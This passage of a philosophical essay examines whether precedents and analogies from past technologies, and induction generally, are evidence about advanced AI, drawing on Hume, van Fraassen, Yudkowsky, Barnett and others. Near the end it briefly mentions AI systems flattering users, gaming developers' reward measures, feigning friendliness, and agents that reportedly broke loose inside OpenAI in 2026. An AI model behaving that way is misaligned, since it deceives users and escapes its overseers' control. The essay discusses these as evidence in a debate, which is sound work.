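Cosmology is a more serious test, because nobody has observed a second universe. Cosmologists regard this as a real constraint. They can't study many universes to work out the laws that govern them, so they compare ours with simulations of what might have been, as *Theoretical Cosmology* (2019) explains. If they find an odd feature in the radiation left over from the early universe, they have to decide whether it needs an explanation or is just a statistical fluke, and unlike most scientists, they can't collect more samples to find out. George Ellis argues in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*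 (2006) that the idea of a law becomes doubtful when it applies to only one object.

Cosmologists avoid the difficulty by not relying on laws about universes. Azhar and Butterfield (2016), in *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology*, argue that cosmology can be good science without any law whose instances are universes. It uses the laws of ordinary physics, which physicists have tested many times on things inside the universe. *What kind of science is cosmology?* (2009) adds that any new laws cosmologists discover will be about parts of the universe and how they are related. Astronomers can also check the assumption that the same laws hold everywhere. Ellis suggests treating separate regions as "mini-universes" and comparing them.

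Astronomers can also observe a single universe at many different times, because light from distant objects left them long ago. This let them test the steady-state model, according to which the universe has always looked much the same on a large scale. They found that it looked different in the distant past, so the model was wrong. *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012) points out that a science without laws of its own may still be able to explain the present state of the universe.

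Azhar and Butterfield say these methods establish that one second after the Big Bang, everything in the part of the universe we can now see was in a dense fireball at about ten billion degrees. They consider this as well established as the fact that plants photosynthesize. But before about 10<sup>-11</sup> seconds, energies were higher than established theories can successfully describe. Most cosmologists accept that there was a very early period of accelerating expansion, called inflation, but the evidence fits many models of it. Many of those models imply a still earlier epoch that produced a vast number of other universes. Azhar and Butterfield call this picture very speculative, because nobody knows the physics of that epoch.

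The support for cosmological claims gets weaker as they approach the origin of the universe, for a reason close to one Philo gives. He says that we learn little about how an embryo develops from knowing how a grown animal moves and feeds, and that we may learn just as little about a world in its "embryo-state" from a finished one. Physicists have since extended well-supported claims to much earlier times by testing their theories at higher and higher energies, but some cosmological claims still concern times earlier than those tests reach.

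Swinburne's example of cosmology therefore shows that we can learn about a unique object, but it doesn't refute Hume's narrower doubt about the object's cause. Swinburne's designer is supposed to explain why there are laws of nature at all, so we can't use those laws to infer the designer as cosmologists use them to infer the fireball. Swinburne relies instead on simplicity. We already explain some events by what people choose to do, and if an agent also explains the laws of nature, we need one basic kind of explanation instead of two. That may be a reason to believe in a designer, but it's a different kind of reason from the one we have for believing in the fireball.

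Temple notes that the objection applies equally to any theory of the universe's origin, including a purely materialistic one, and that Hume regarded all such theories as mere conjectures. Hume thus seems to have accepted this consequence of his narrower doubt. It is harder to accept now that scientists work on the earliest moments of the universe, but it is still acceptable because many of them would also call their ideas about those moments conjectures.

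### The strength of the analogy

Replies to Swinburne's paper concentrated on other weaknesses. Olding (1971), in a reply also called *The Argument from Design*, attacked its dualism, the assumption that minds are something more than bodies. Swinburne's argument requires an agent without a body, but every agent we have met has one. Swinburne (1972) answered that the most general laws of nature have no scientific explanation, so the only explanation left is that an agent intended them.

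Doore (1980), in *The Argument From Design*, held that even a dualist can accept most of the important objections to the design argument. He observed that melodies and dances start and stop, whereas the laws of nature operate constantly. He also thought that Swinburne's argument supports many gods at least as well as one. Swinburne had replied to Hume that several gods would leave different styles of work in different places, as builders do in a city, so gravity might follow a slightly different law in one region. Doore answered that the gods could have worked together, and that the universe shows many signs of design by committee.

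These criticisms are compatible with what Swinburne says about uniqueness. His aim was not to assess how strong the analogy is, "but only to claim that everything turns on it". He thought listing the similarities and differences was perhaps a job for the preacher and the poet.

Philo's sweeping objection therefore fails, though his modest one survives. A thing's uniqueness can't by itself rule out inferences about it, because everything is unique under some description. The objection that nobody has tested whether our knowledge extends to the case in question is much better. It allows inferences about the motion of the earth and the early fireball but still leaves the designer in doubt. It also identifies the kind of evidence that would change the skeptic's mind, which Galileo supplied for the planets.

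### Van Fraassen on what nobody can see

Swinburne took it for granted that physicists had been right to infer particles they couldn't see. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science doesn't require anyone to believe in them. He calls a theory empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things and events are true, including claims about those that nobody ever observes. His view, which he named constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Scientific realists hold that science aims at the truth about unobservable things too.

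Van Fraassen calls something observable if people could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because anyone who travelled close enough would see them. Dinosaurs are observable too, although nobody was there to see them. Bacteria are unobservable because people can't see them without a microscope. Someone looking into a microscope sees an image, and van Fraassen thinks she can remain agnostic about whether it shows a real bacterium.

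The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) stresses that the doctrine concerns the aim of science, so someone can hold it and still believe in electrons. But van Fraassen described himself as agnostic about the unobservable entities in scientific theories. He was therefore a selective skeptic, who would believe a theory's claims about a moon nobody had seen but not its claims about electrons, even if the same observations supported both.

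One reason for stopping there is caution. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory need not be true. For any theory T, then,

P(T is true) ≤ P(T is empirically adequate).

A chemist who is 95% sure that atomic theory is right about everything observable can be at most 95% sure that the theory is true, and may be much less sure. Realists might say that since she has already gone beyond her evidence, she may as well believe the whole theory. Van Fraassen replied that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb" is not a principle of epistemology.

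Believing only that a theory fits everything observable is safer than believing it is true, but believing only that it fits everything observed so far is safer still. Gideon Rosen pointed out that our evidence doesn't favor the hypothesis that the theory fits everything observable over the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. If we shouldn't believe in electrons because a weaker hypothesis fits the evidence equally well, then we shouldn't believe in unseen moons or tomorrow's sunrise either.

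John Norton's critical chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) quotes van Fraassen's own worry that "by parity of reasoning" his arguments would show that evidence never warrants a conclusion that goes beyond it. Van Fraassen called that result "quite unacceptable", since people draw such conclusions every day. He tries to explain in the next two pages how he avoids it, but Norton says he has not been able to understand them.

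### Whether the line is arbitrary

Some critics directly attacked the distinction between observable and unobservable things. Grover Maxwell had argued in 1962 that there is a continuous series from looking through a windowpane to looking through glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one, with no natural point where observation stops. Van Fraassen could easily reply that many useful words are vague, and that "observable" needs only clear cases on each side.

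Paul Churchland's objection is harder to answer. We can't see distant moons because of where we are, and we can't see viruses because of how big we are. People happen to be able to change their location but not their size. Creatures that could shrink but not travel would draw the line between observable and unobservable things somewhere else. Churchland concluded that the distinction is "only very feebly principled" and too weak for the use van Fraassen makes of it. He also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye, who would believe in viruses. A human with her eye to an electron microscope is in effectively the same position, but according to van Fraassen she can't claim to have observed a virus.

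Van Fraassen answered that what is observable depends on who belongs to our community of inquirers. If we counted the humanoids as members, viruses would become observable; otherwise, the humanoids would just be reliable instruments. He added that what we can experience ought to affect what we believe, because experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, a slogan he later called a mistake. Norton shows how odd the consequences are with migratory birds, which can sense the earth's magnetic field. If people acquired the same sense, constructive empiricists could believe in the field. They can't believe in it from compass readings, although these may map it better than the birds do.

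Ian Hacking defended the accuracy of microscopes with the example of a machine that makes the same grid in smaller and smaller sizes, until it is too small to see. Under a microscope, the tiny grid has the same shape as the large ones. Microscopes that work by unrelated physical processes all show that shape, and Hacking asked whether this could be a gigantic coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that saying we made the tiny grid that way assumes what is in dispute. He also denied that persistent similarities must have a true explanation, and without that premise the agreement between microscopes does not show that they are accurate.

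He later gave a more interesting reason for distrusting microscopes. When a tree is reflected in a pond, we can look at both the tree and its reflection and check how their positions correspond. We can't do this for a paramecium, because nobody can see one without an instrument. This reason concerns the quality of the evidence, as Philo's did, and it would distinguish paramecia from moons. But Hacking's grids seem to weaken it considerably. We can check a microscope on grids that are just large enough to see. Trusting it on slightly smaller grids is a small extrapolation from observed cases to unobserved ones, and van Fraassen was willing to accept larger extrapolations about distant moons. To reject this one, he would need a reason to expect microscopes to become unreliable at exactly the size where objects become too small to see with the naked eye.

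### Psillos and the bad lot

Stathis Psillos made the charge of selective skepticism against another of van Fraassen's arguments. Inference to the best explanation is the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Someone who hears scratching in the wall and finds that the cheese has gone concludes that there is a mouse. Realists use the same rule to argue for electrons. Van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Psillos replied that this worry applies to observable things too, because if scientists may have failed to think of the true theory, they may also have failed to think of an empirically adequate one.

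*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al. 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, defends his position. Van Fraassen can concede a good deal to Psillos without contradicting himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he never endorsed a rule that we should believe the best explanation to be empirically adequate. He also has a permissive view of rationality, on which any consistent and coherent set of beliefs is rational, so a person can rationally believe in both mice and electrons or only in mice.

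That still leaves the question of why science should aim at truth about everything observable and not just about what people have observed. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen answered in 2003 that the more cautious aim would give scientists no scientific reason to do experiments that produce something new, yet good scientists do such experiments all the time. Van Fraassen also refused to limit belief to private experiences. He considered philosophers' "sense-data" to be theoretical entities themselves, taken from armchair psychology.

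The point about experiments is a sensible reason for saying that science aims beyond past observations, but it doesn't show that we have better evidence about unseen moons than about electrons. James Ladyman, one of van Fraassen's defenders in 1997, later found another difficulty. Calling an unobserved moon "observable" means saying what would happen if someone were near it, and empiricists would rather not commit to facts about what is merely possible. Monton and van Fraassen replied that the claim follows from facts about the moon and about human eyes, and that we have to rely on our best current theories for those facts. Ladyman answered in 2004 that no amount of observation could establish such a claim unless science had discovered real laws. On either account, we need to trust inferences beyond what we have observed to find out which things are observable.

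McMullin (2003), in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism*, asked whether van Fraassen's attack on the arguments for realism left him entitled to the realism he kept. By 2007 van Fraassen had more or less conceded that it didn't, at least on evidential grounds. He wrote that "there is no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond our evidence" and that he did not believe in "such a thing as Induction, in any form". Any rationale for drawing the line at the observable would therefore have to rest at least partly on something other than evidence. Norton concludes that the view was based on a general skepticism about induction from the start and is properly called "constructive skepticism".

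Van Fraassen's final position is consistent, but it no longer claims that the evidence for electrons is worse than the evidence for unseen moons, which is the claim that would have troubled a realist. A person can decide to believe only in what people could observe, much as she can decide never to bet more than ten pounds. Her limit may suit her, but it doesn't give a scientist whose dozen microscopes all show the same thing any reason to adopt it.

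## Which objections to AI precedents apply to all induction

A person could adopt a limit like van Fraassen's for AI and decline, as a personal policy, to draw conclusions from past technologies. People who reject AI precedents usually make the stronger claim that the old cases are bad evidence, so nobody should rely on them. Only some of their reasons would also discredit inferences that everybody makes.

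### The parity argument for AI precedents

Nobody in the AI dispute seems to have published the companions-in-guilt argument for precedents step by step, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction. F stands for whatever the objector finds wrong with inferring something about AI from a precedent.

1. If F makes past cases worthless as evidence about advanced AI, then it makes past cases worthless as evidence in any other inference that has F.
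2. The inferences that lead people to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, a new bridge to stand and a new drug to work also have F.
3. In those inferences, past cases are worth something as evidence.
4. So F does not make past cases worthless as evidence about advanced AI.

Premises 1 and 2 together make up the parity premise, and premise 3 is that the companions are in good standing. An objector can resist premise 1 with a stopping rule, or premise 2 by showing that the companions don't have F. The argument doesn't apply to someone who claims only that F weakens the evidence, but that person then has to say by how much.

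The three companions differ in how closely they repeat the past. Tomorrow's sunrise will be much like thousands of others. A new bridge may combine familiar materials in a design that nobody has tried at that site. Regulators approve a new drug after trials on perhaps a few thousand volunteers, and then millions of people take it, many of them older or sicker than the volunteers were. Bridges sometimes fall and regulators sometimes withdraw drugs, but premise 3 requires only that past cases provide some evidence, and an engineer who ignored how earlier bridges had behaved would be incompetent.

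An argument by entailment would also need the premise that all induction is reasoning by analogy, so that giving up analogies would mean giving up induction as a whole. Philosophers dispute that premise, and the argument above does not need it.

What F stands for varies from one objector to another. People who reject AI precedents rely on at least six principles:

1. AI differs from every past case in some respect.
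2. There is no single correct reference class for AI.
3. Nothing independent of past cases shows that they are a guide to AI.
4. AI lies outside the range of cases anyone has observed.
5. AI differs from past cases in a respect known to affect the outcome.
6. Inferences of this type have a bad record.

People who say "AI is different" could mean the first, the fourth or the fifth, and they don't always say which.

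### Bare novelty

Someone who calls AI unlike anything before it may mean only that no past case matches it in every respect. That is true, but it is true of every new case. Let P be the set of past cases. Then

∀n [n ∉ P → ∃D (Dn ∧ ∀p ∈ P, ¬Dp)],

because D can be the property of being identical to n, which n has and nothing in P has.

Ordinary descriptions can also make a case the first of its kind, so the point does not depend on that property, which may look like a trick. Tomorrow's sunrise will be the first on its date. The bridge will be the first to carry that road across that river, and nobody had swallowed the drug before its developers made it. Swinburne relied on the same fact when he answered Hume about the universe.

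The forecaster David Manheim (2020) gives a less obvious example in *Multitudinous outside views*. Suppose we want to know how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. But Kim is also the dictator of a small nuclear power who knows that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear program, and Manheim points out that nobody else fits that description. So Kim has no precedent, but we can still be confident that he won't live to 150.

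In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) quoted a paper's argument that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. If novelty alone were a reason to reject a precedent for AI, it would equally be a reason to reject the precedents for sunrises, bridges and drugs.

### Reference class tennis

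Taking the outside view means forecasting from how a reference class of similar cases turned out, without going into the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, complains about what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one.

His example is the singularity, by which he means an explosive growth in intelligence as AI improves itself. A LessWrong user called taw had classed it with beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which, taw said, had ever come true. Hanson put it in a class of great accelerations. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a future economy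 that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick one containing the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones. That class suggests that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative. Whichever class turns out to be right, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled it and not the others.

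Yudkowsky was objecting to people who name a reference class and then declare further argument a waste of time. Hanson protested in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end the discussion. The complaint is fair against someone who does, but it would prove far too much as a reason to ignore reference classes altogether.

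A proposition can fall under several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that versions of all the main accounts of probability have this problem. Philosophers had usually regarded it as a problem for frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class, and many thought it was fatal to that view. Subjectivists, for example, take probabilities to be degrees of belief. If any consistent degrees of belief will do, probabilities give us little guidance, and if our beliefs should follow frequencies, we still have to know which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that redefining probability as degree of belief still leaves the hard task of working out what facts should constrain those degrees.

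The title of Hájek's paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", could serve as a slogan for companions-in-guilt arguments, though he isn't defending frequentism. His own remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. For example, John Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman, and another given that he also has tuberculosis. The two don't conflict, because they are conditional on different information. This removes the puzzle about which is Smith's true probability, but his insurer still has to decide which one to use, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

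Predictions about bridges and drugs also face the reference class problem. A bridge may belong to the classes of suspension bridges, bridges on clay and bridges by a particular contractor, each with a different failure rate. A patient given a drug may be over 70, diabetic and a former smoker. The choice of class makes no practical difference when we predict the sunrise. We could class tomorrow with all past mornings, with days in the life of a middle-aged star, or with days on which somebody had predicted the end of the world, and we would still expect the sun to rise.

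That suggests a narrower objection to AI precedents, that the plausible reference classes give estimates that differ too much. Freitas Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Such a wide range is a good reason to be unsure about AI, and there is no similar range for the sunrise. But this is different from objecting that no class is the single correct one, which applies to predicting tomorrow's sunrise as much as to AI.

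*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that reference classes are a real problem. It calls a set of forecasts calibrated if their average probability equals the frequency of the predicted events. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so forecasters can choose one they expect to be calibrated on the set that matters. An insurer with a million customers can do this by comparing methods against its records. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistical tools alone can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of advanced AI and the bridge are both individual cases, so this difficulty applies to both.

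### No independent support

An objector may ask what evidence, other than more past cases, shows that the history of electricity is a guide to AI. Hume asked the same kind of question about whether bread that nourished us in the past will nourish us again. An astronomer who derives tomorrow's sunrise from the earth's rotation, an engineer who calculates the load on a girder, and a pharmacologist who explains what a drug does to a cell all rely on knowledge that people gained by observing some cases and assuming that others would be like them.

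Mathematics can look like the independent support that Hume couldn't find. Suppose that over some large population of days, a forecaster's probabilities of rain are too high by 20 percentage points on average. She might be lucky, and look nearly accurate on the days we happen to check. *A Unifying Perspective* uses a standard inequality to limit how often this can happen. In samples of d forecasts, the share of possible samples whose average error differs from the population's by at least ε in a given direction is at most

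exp(−dε²/2).

For the forecaster to appear less than 5 points too high, ε must be at least 0.15. At most about 10% of possible 200-day samples would be that far off, as would at most about 0.4% of 500-day samples. So most large samples resemble the population they come from, and a good record so far is a sign of a good record in future.

But the theorem is about days from a single population, and it can't show that next year's days belong to the same population as last year's, which they may not if the climate is changing. *A Unifying Perspective* acknowledges this limit and says that justifying induction is not its aim.

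The demand for independent support therefore applies to all induction, including the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. A critic could reasonably ask for less, such as ordinary evidence that new technologies tend to spread as older ones did, but would then be taking induction for granted.

### Outside the observed range

A pattern that holds throughout the observed range may not hold beyond it, and nobody has observed an AI that greatly outperforms humans at everything. How widely this objection applies depends on how we measure the range. If we measure it by date, the objection applies to every forecast, because every forecast is about a date later than any that people have observed. Other measures have much the same problem. For example, the human population will probably be larger tomorrow than ever before, so measuring by population would cast doubt even on the prediction that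 the sun will rise. To avoid this, the objector has to name a quantity that might matter to the prediction, such as how capable a technology is.

The inference that the sun will rise is then safe, as are the inferences behind most bridges and prescriptions, though not all. When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in Washington State in 1940, longer suspension bridges were already standing, so its length was well within engineers' experience, but its deck was unusually narrow and shallow for that length. Four months later it twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. A doctor faces a similar uncertainty when she prescribes a drug to a 90-year-old after a trial whose oldest volunteer was 75. The trial is still evidence about her patient, but she would be wise to start with a low dose and watch him closely.

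In his exchange with Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) set a much stricter limit. He said an outside view needs data close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of the same die, and concluded there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. By that standard there would be no outside view of bridges either, since engineers study each collapse and build the next bridge differently. Hanson replied that people can make useful comparisons without such data, and that crude statistical models often beat sophisticated human judgment.

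Yudkowsky's 2010 essay uses a looser test. In his example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said 1 day before. They would have done better to rely on that answer than on their plans. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. He thinks no set of past cases resembles self-improving AI that closely.

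Sunrises and routine bridges pass this test. The first pregnant patient to take a drug fails it if the trials excluded pregnant women, as they often do. But Yudkowsky offers it as a test of when we can take the past frequency as our forecast and stop looking for further arguments. A doctor treating a pregnant woman should look for further evidence while still using the trial results. Failing the test is a reason to consider evidence beyond the precedents, which is much weaker than a reason to ignore them.

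People who defend precedents also accept a limit of this kind. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to predict electricity or computers. For the same reason, they decline to forecast beyond the stage of AI their essay describes, although that stage is far more advanced than today's. So they and their critics disagree about where this limit lies, and pointing out that tomorrow is also outside the observed range won't settle that disagreement.

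### Differences known to matter

A traveler who has seen the sun rise every morning in Rome flies to Tromsø, in the far north of Norway, in December. She shouldn't expect it to rise the next day, because the sun stays below the horizon there for weeks in midwinter. An engineer whose bridges have all stood on rock shouldn't assume that the same foundations will hold on clay. If the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, a doctor shouldn't give the standard dose to a patient whose kidneys have failed.

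None of these warnings is a reason to doubt predictions about the next sunrise in Rome, another bridge on rock or a patient with healthy kidneys. If F is a difference known to affect the outcome, the usual companions don't have it, so premise 2 is false and the parity argument fails.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) distinguish this kind of objection from one based only on novelty. They discuss a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors in which AI erodes humanity's shared knowledge. People have often raised such alarms before, including about the printing press and the internet. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI might be different, but not merely because it is new. Earlier tools mostly stored and spread the products of human reasoning, while AI agents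 can do the reasoning itself. They argue that any claim that AI breaks the pattern has to rest on that difference.

Their simplified version of the model shows why the difference could matter. Each year, the stock of general knowledge G loses a fraction δ. It also gains λe, where e is the average effort people put into working things out and λ is the rate at which this effort adds to public knowledge:

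G<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − δ)G + λe.

The stock stops changing when gains equal losses, at G = λe/δ. Printing presumably raised λ, because it made ideas easier to share. If AI agents instead halve e and nothing else changes, G eventually halves.

The objection has the right form, but the evidence that this will happen is still limited. Acemoglu and his co-authors didn't measure how sharply people reduce their effort when AI does the work, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important unknown. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. AI can also add to public knowledge directly, as the program AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins.

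Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons similarly about jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He first explains why workers recovered from earlier waves of automation. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and later offices, because farming was only one of many useful things they could do. He expects AI to match human mental abilities so broadly that it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. If so, displaced workers will lack the alternatives that made the earlier recoveries possible.

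He is more careful about speed. AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, but he says this alone shows only that the transition will be unusually painful, not that employment won't recover. So a difference between AI and earlier technologies can undermine a precedent for one prediction without undermining it for another. By May 2026 he was more hopeful about jobs, according to Fortune (2026), and was arguing from precedent himself by citing the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can increase demand.

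The AI Futures Project expects AI to spread faster than older technologies for a comparable reason. AI is so general, and in some ways so much like a person, that a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, whereas factory owners had no such easy way to start using electric motors.

People may be wrong about any of these differences, and some are hard to check before advanced AI exists, but naming one gives a reason that doesn't apply to every induction. If an objector says only that AI might differ in some important way that nobody has noticed, the objection also applies to tomorrow, the bridge and the drug.

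### A bad record

Many drugs that work in mice do nothing for people. A researcher who distrusts mouse studies for this reason can still trust a large human trial and expect the sun to rise. Objecting to a type of inference because of its bad record also requires induction, since the past failures are evidence that the next inference of that type will probably fail. Such an objection couldn't support inductive skepticism without undermining itself.

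The track records cited in the AI dispute support different conclusions. Kallel and El Louadi think the long series of false alarms about mental decline should make us less inclined to believe a new one, though it doesn't prove the new one false. In 2005 Hanson suggested a record that would count against people who call AI unprecedented. It would collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and show how many of the events happened and how long they took. He gave no figures. Yudkowsky answered that when Hanson chose that class of predictions, he already had a good idea of what he would find, and asked why he hadn't chosen predictions by people whose names end in N, as Hanson's does.

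Records of AI forecasting also need checking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that people commonly exaggerate the optimism of the field's early years, which skeptics like to cite. According to the paper, this optimism was concentrated among a few prominent figures, while others, including the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. Recent forecasts have often been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two difficult tests. AI experts underestimated it even more.

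How widely an objection of this kind applies depends on how broadly the objector defines the type of inference. If most forecasts of new technologies from the history of older ones have failed, that is a serious objection to using electricity as a precedent for AI, but not to expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Every kind of inference from past cases sometimes fails, but that is no more an objection to AI precedents than to expecting a bridge to hold because it has held before.

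## Comparisons closer to AI than induction in general

An objection to AI precedents that doesn't apply to predictions about sunrises or bridges may still apply to other inferences the objector relies on. Governments act on estimates of the chance of nuclear war, although no two nuclear powers have fought one. Scientists calculate what would happen in climates that nobody has experienced. These inferences have more in common with predictions about AI than predictions about sunrises do, so it is harder to justify trusting them while rejecting predictions about AI.

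These closer comparisons are also easier to give up. Nobody can live without induction, but many sensible people distrust every figure for the chance of nuclear war. So a companion that does well on Cowie's test of companionship tends to do badly on the test of costliness, and vice versa.

Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. If the parity premise is true and the companion is in good standing, the skeptic's objection fails. The chance that at least one of these premises is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false, so

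P(the objection fails) ≥ P(parity) + P(good standing) − 1.

Suppose a listener is 99% sure that induction is in good standing but only 30% sure that the objection applies to all of it. The argument then guarantees only a 29% probability that the objection fails. For estimates of nuclear war, she might be 70% sure that they are in good standing and 80% sure that the objection applies to them, which guarantees 50%. Estimates of human extinction through nuclear war are closer still to estimates of extinction through AI. She might be 95% sure that the objection applies to those but only 30% sure that they are in good standing, which guarantees 25%. These invented figures show how a companion with an intermediate likeness to AI can make the best argument.

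How hard it is to give up a form of reasoning also depends on the skeptic. A defense minister would find it harder than a novelist to stop thinking about the chance of nuclear war. But pointing to something a particular skeptic relies on is only a tu quoque unless relying on it is reasonable.

### Golden retrievers and current trends

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the example of a chimpanzee that attacks the people who raised it. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, and suspects that a friendly dog would have undermined her point. He also asks why people compare AI training to human evolution rather than to what a person learns in a lifetime. Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an idea, and that the chimpanzee shows how an AI could turn out badly despite a careful upbringing, but not that this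 is likely. He says anyone who wants to use analogies as evidence should collect all the relevant cases, including those that evoke the wrong picture.

Comparing dogs and chimpanzees more carefully doesn't help much. Dogs are unusual, because people have domesticated very few species. But breeders selected dogs for good behavior, much as developers select AI systems, and nobody has done that with chimpanzees. To decide which animal is the better precedent for AI, we would have to know which of these facts matters, and if we knew that, we would have little need for either precedent.

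Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself. He expects AIs to learn from human data, share many of our concepts and do jobs designed for people, which he calls "a straightforward extrapolation of current trends". He also expects customers to want systems they can trust, developers to test and select for trustworthiness, and progress to be gradual.

David Manheim objected in the comments that these future AIs don't exist yet either, so Barnett must also be inferring what they will be like from something else. The word "straightforward" suggests that continuing in a straight line is simpler or safer than expecting exponential or sudden change, but Barnett gave no reason to think so. Manheim wrote that without an explicit model, such an extrapolation is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". An open analogy at least makes the argument clear.

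Part of Barnett's complaint applies equally to extrapolation, because people can select trends to suit their conclusions just as they select animals. In 2024, a forecaster who extrapolated from chatbots becoming more obedient would have imagined a different future from one who extrapolated from their becoming more capable of doing harm. But Barnett also complains that the similarities are shallow, and this objection is weaker against extrapolation. A language model and its successor usually have the same developer and similar training methods and data, none of which either shares with a chimpanzee.

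Manheim's reply also lacks the premise that the companion is acceptable. He thinks this kind of extrapolation is worse than analogy, and does not argue that analogy is acceptable because the extrapolation is. Barnett could easily give up his picture, because he had said that it was not an argument. It would be much harder for him to give up all inference from present AI to future AI, since the detailed arguments he wants have to start from systems that people have observed.

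Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested presenting a second plausible analogy alongside the first and explaining where AI lies between them. This would make selective use of analogies easier to notice, although someone would still have to choose the two analogies.

Barnett later used analogies himself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for comparing AI training to evolution, because natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the network's parameters directly. They conclude that human learning is the "more accurate analogy". For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. They also cite cars, planes and electricity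 as technologies that became safer through repeated testing. The paper is compatible with Barnett's earlier view that some analogies are fine. It also gives a reason for preferring one comparison to another, which he didn't do for the golden retriever.

The same essay contains a companions-in-guilt argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because many goals could lead it to act friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence of a plot, we don't take the second possibility seriously.

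If Yudkowsky and Soares relied only on the number of possible motives, parity would hold. But they add that developers trained the AI repeatedly until it said friendly things. Nobody trained the coworker like that, and we know a lot about why people bake. A job applicant who has rehearsed with a coach is a closer companion to the AI. Her charm at the interview is weaker evidence about her character than the cookies are about the coworker's, though most employers would still give it some weight. This closer comparison makes parity more plausible, but it also means a skeptic gives up less by rejecting the evidence in both cases.

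Barnett and colleagues consider AI risks most plausible when they have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users and gaming the measures developers use to reward good work. By that standard, the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 made some graver risks plausible too.

### Extinction, nuclear war and darkened skies

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that extinction by AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", but added that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". They rank predictions by how closely the new case resembles past ones. Coin tosses have the closest resemblance. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone has a weaker resemblance to past cases, because it could count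 as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They consider the resemblance much weaker still for extinction by AI.

They also say that they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, so pointing out that every event is unique doesn't answer their objection. They doubt that anyone can justify a probability for this particular event well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it.

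Narayanan and Kapoor also consider kinds of support other than past frequencies, such as a forecaster's judgment. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the estimates from people with a record of accurate forecasting were at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record on other questions doesn't help us choose between the two groups' estimates, because it is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events.

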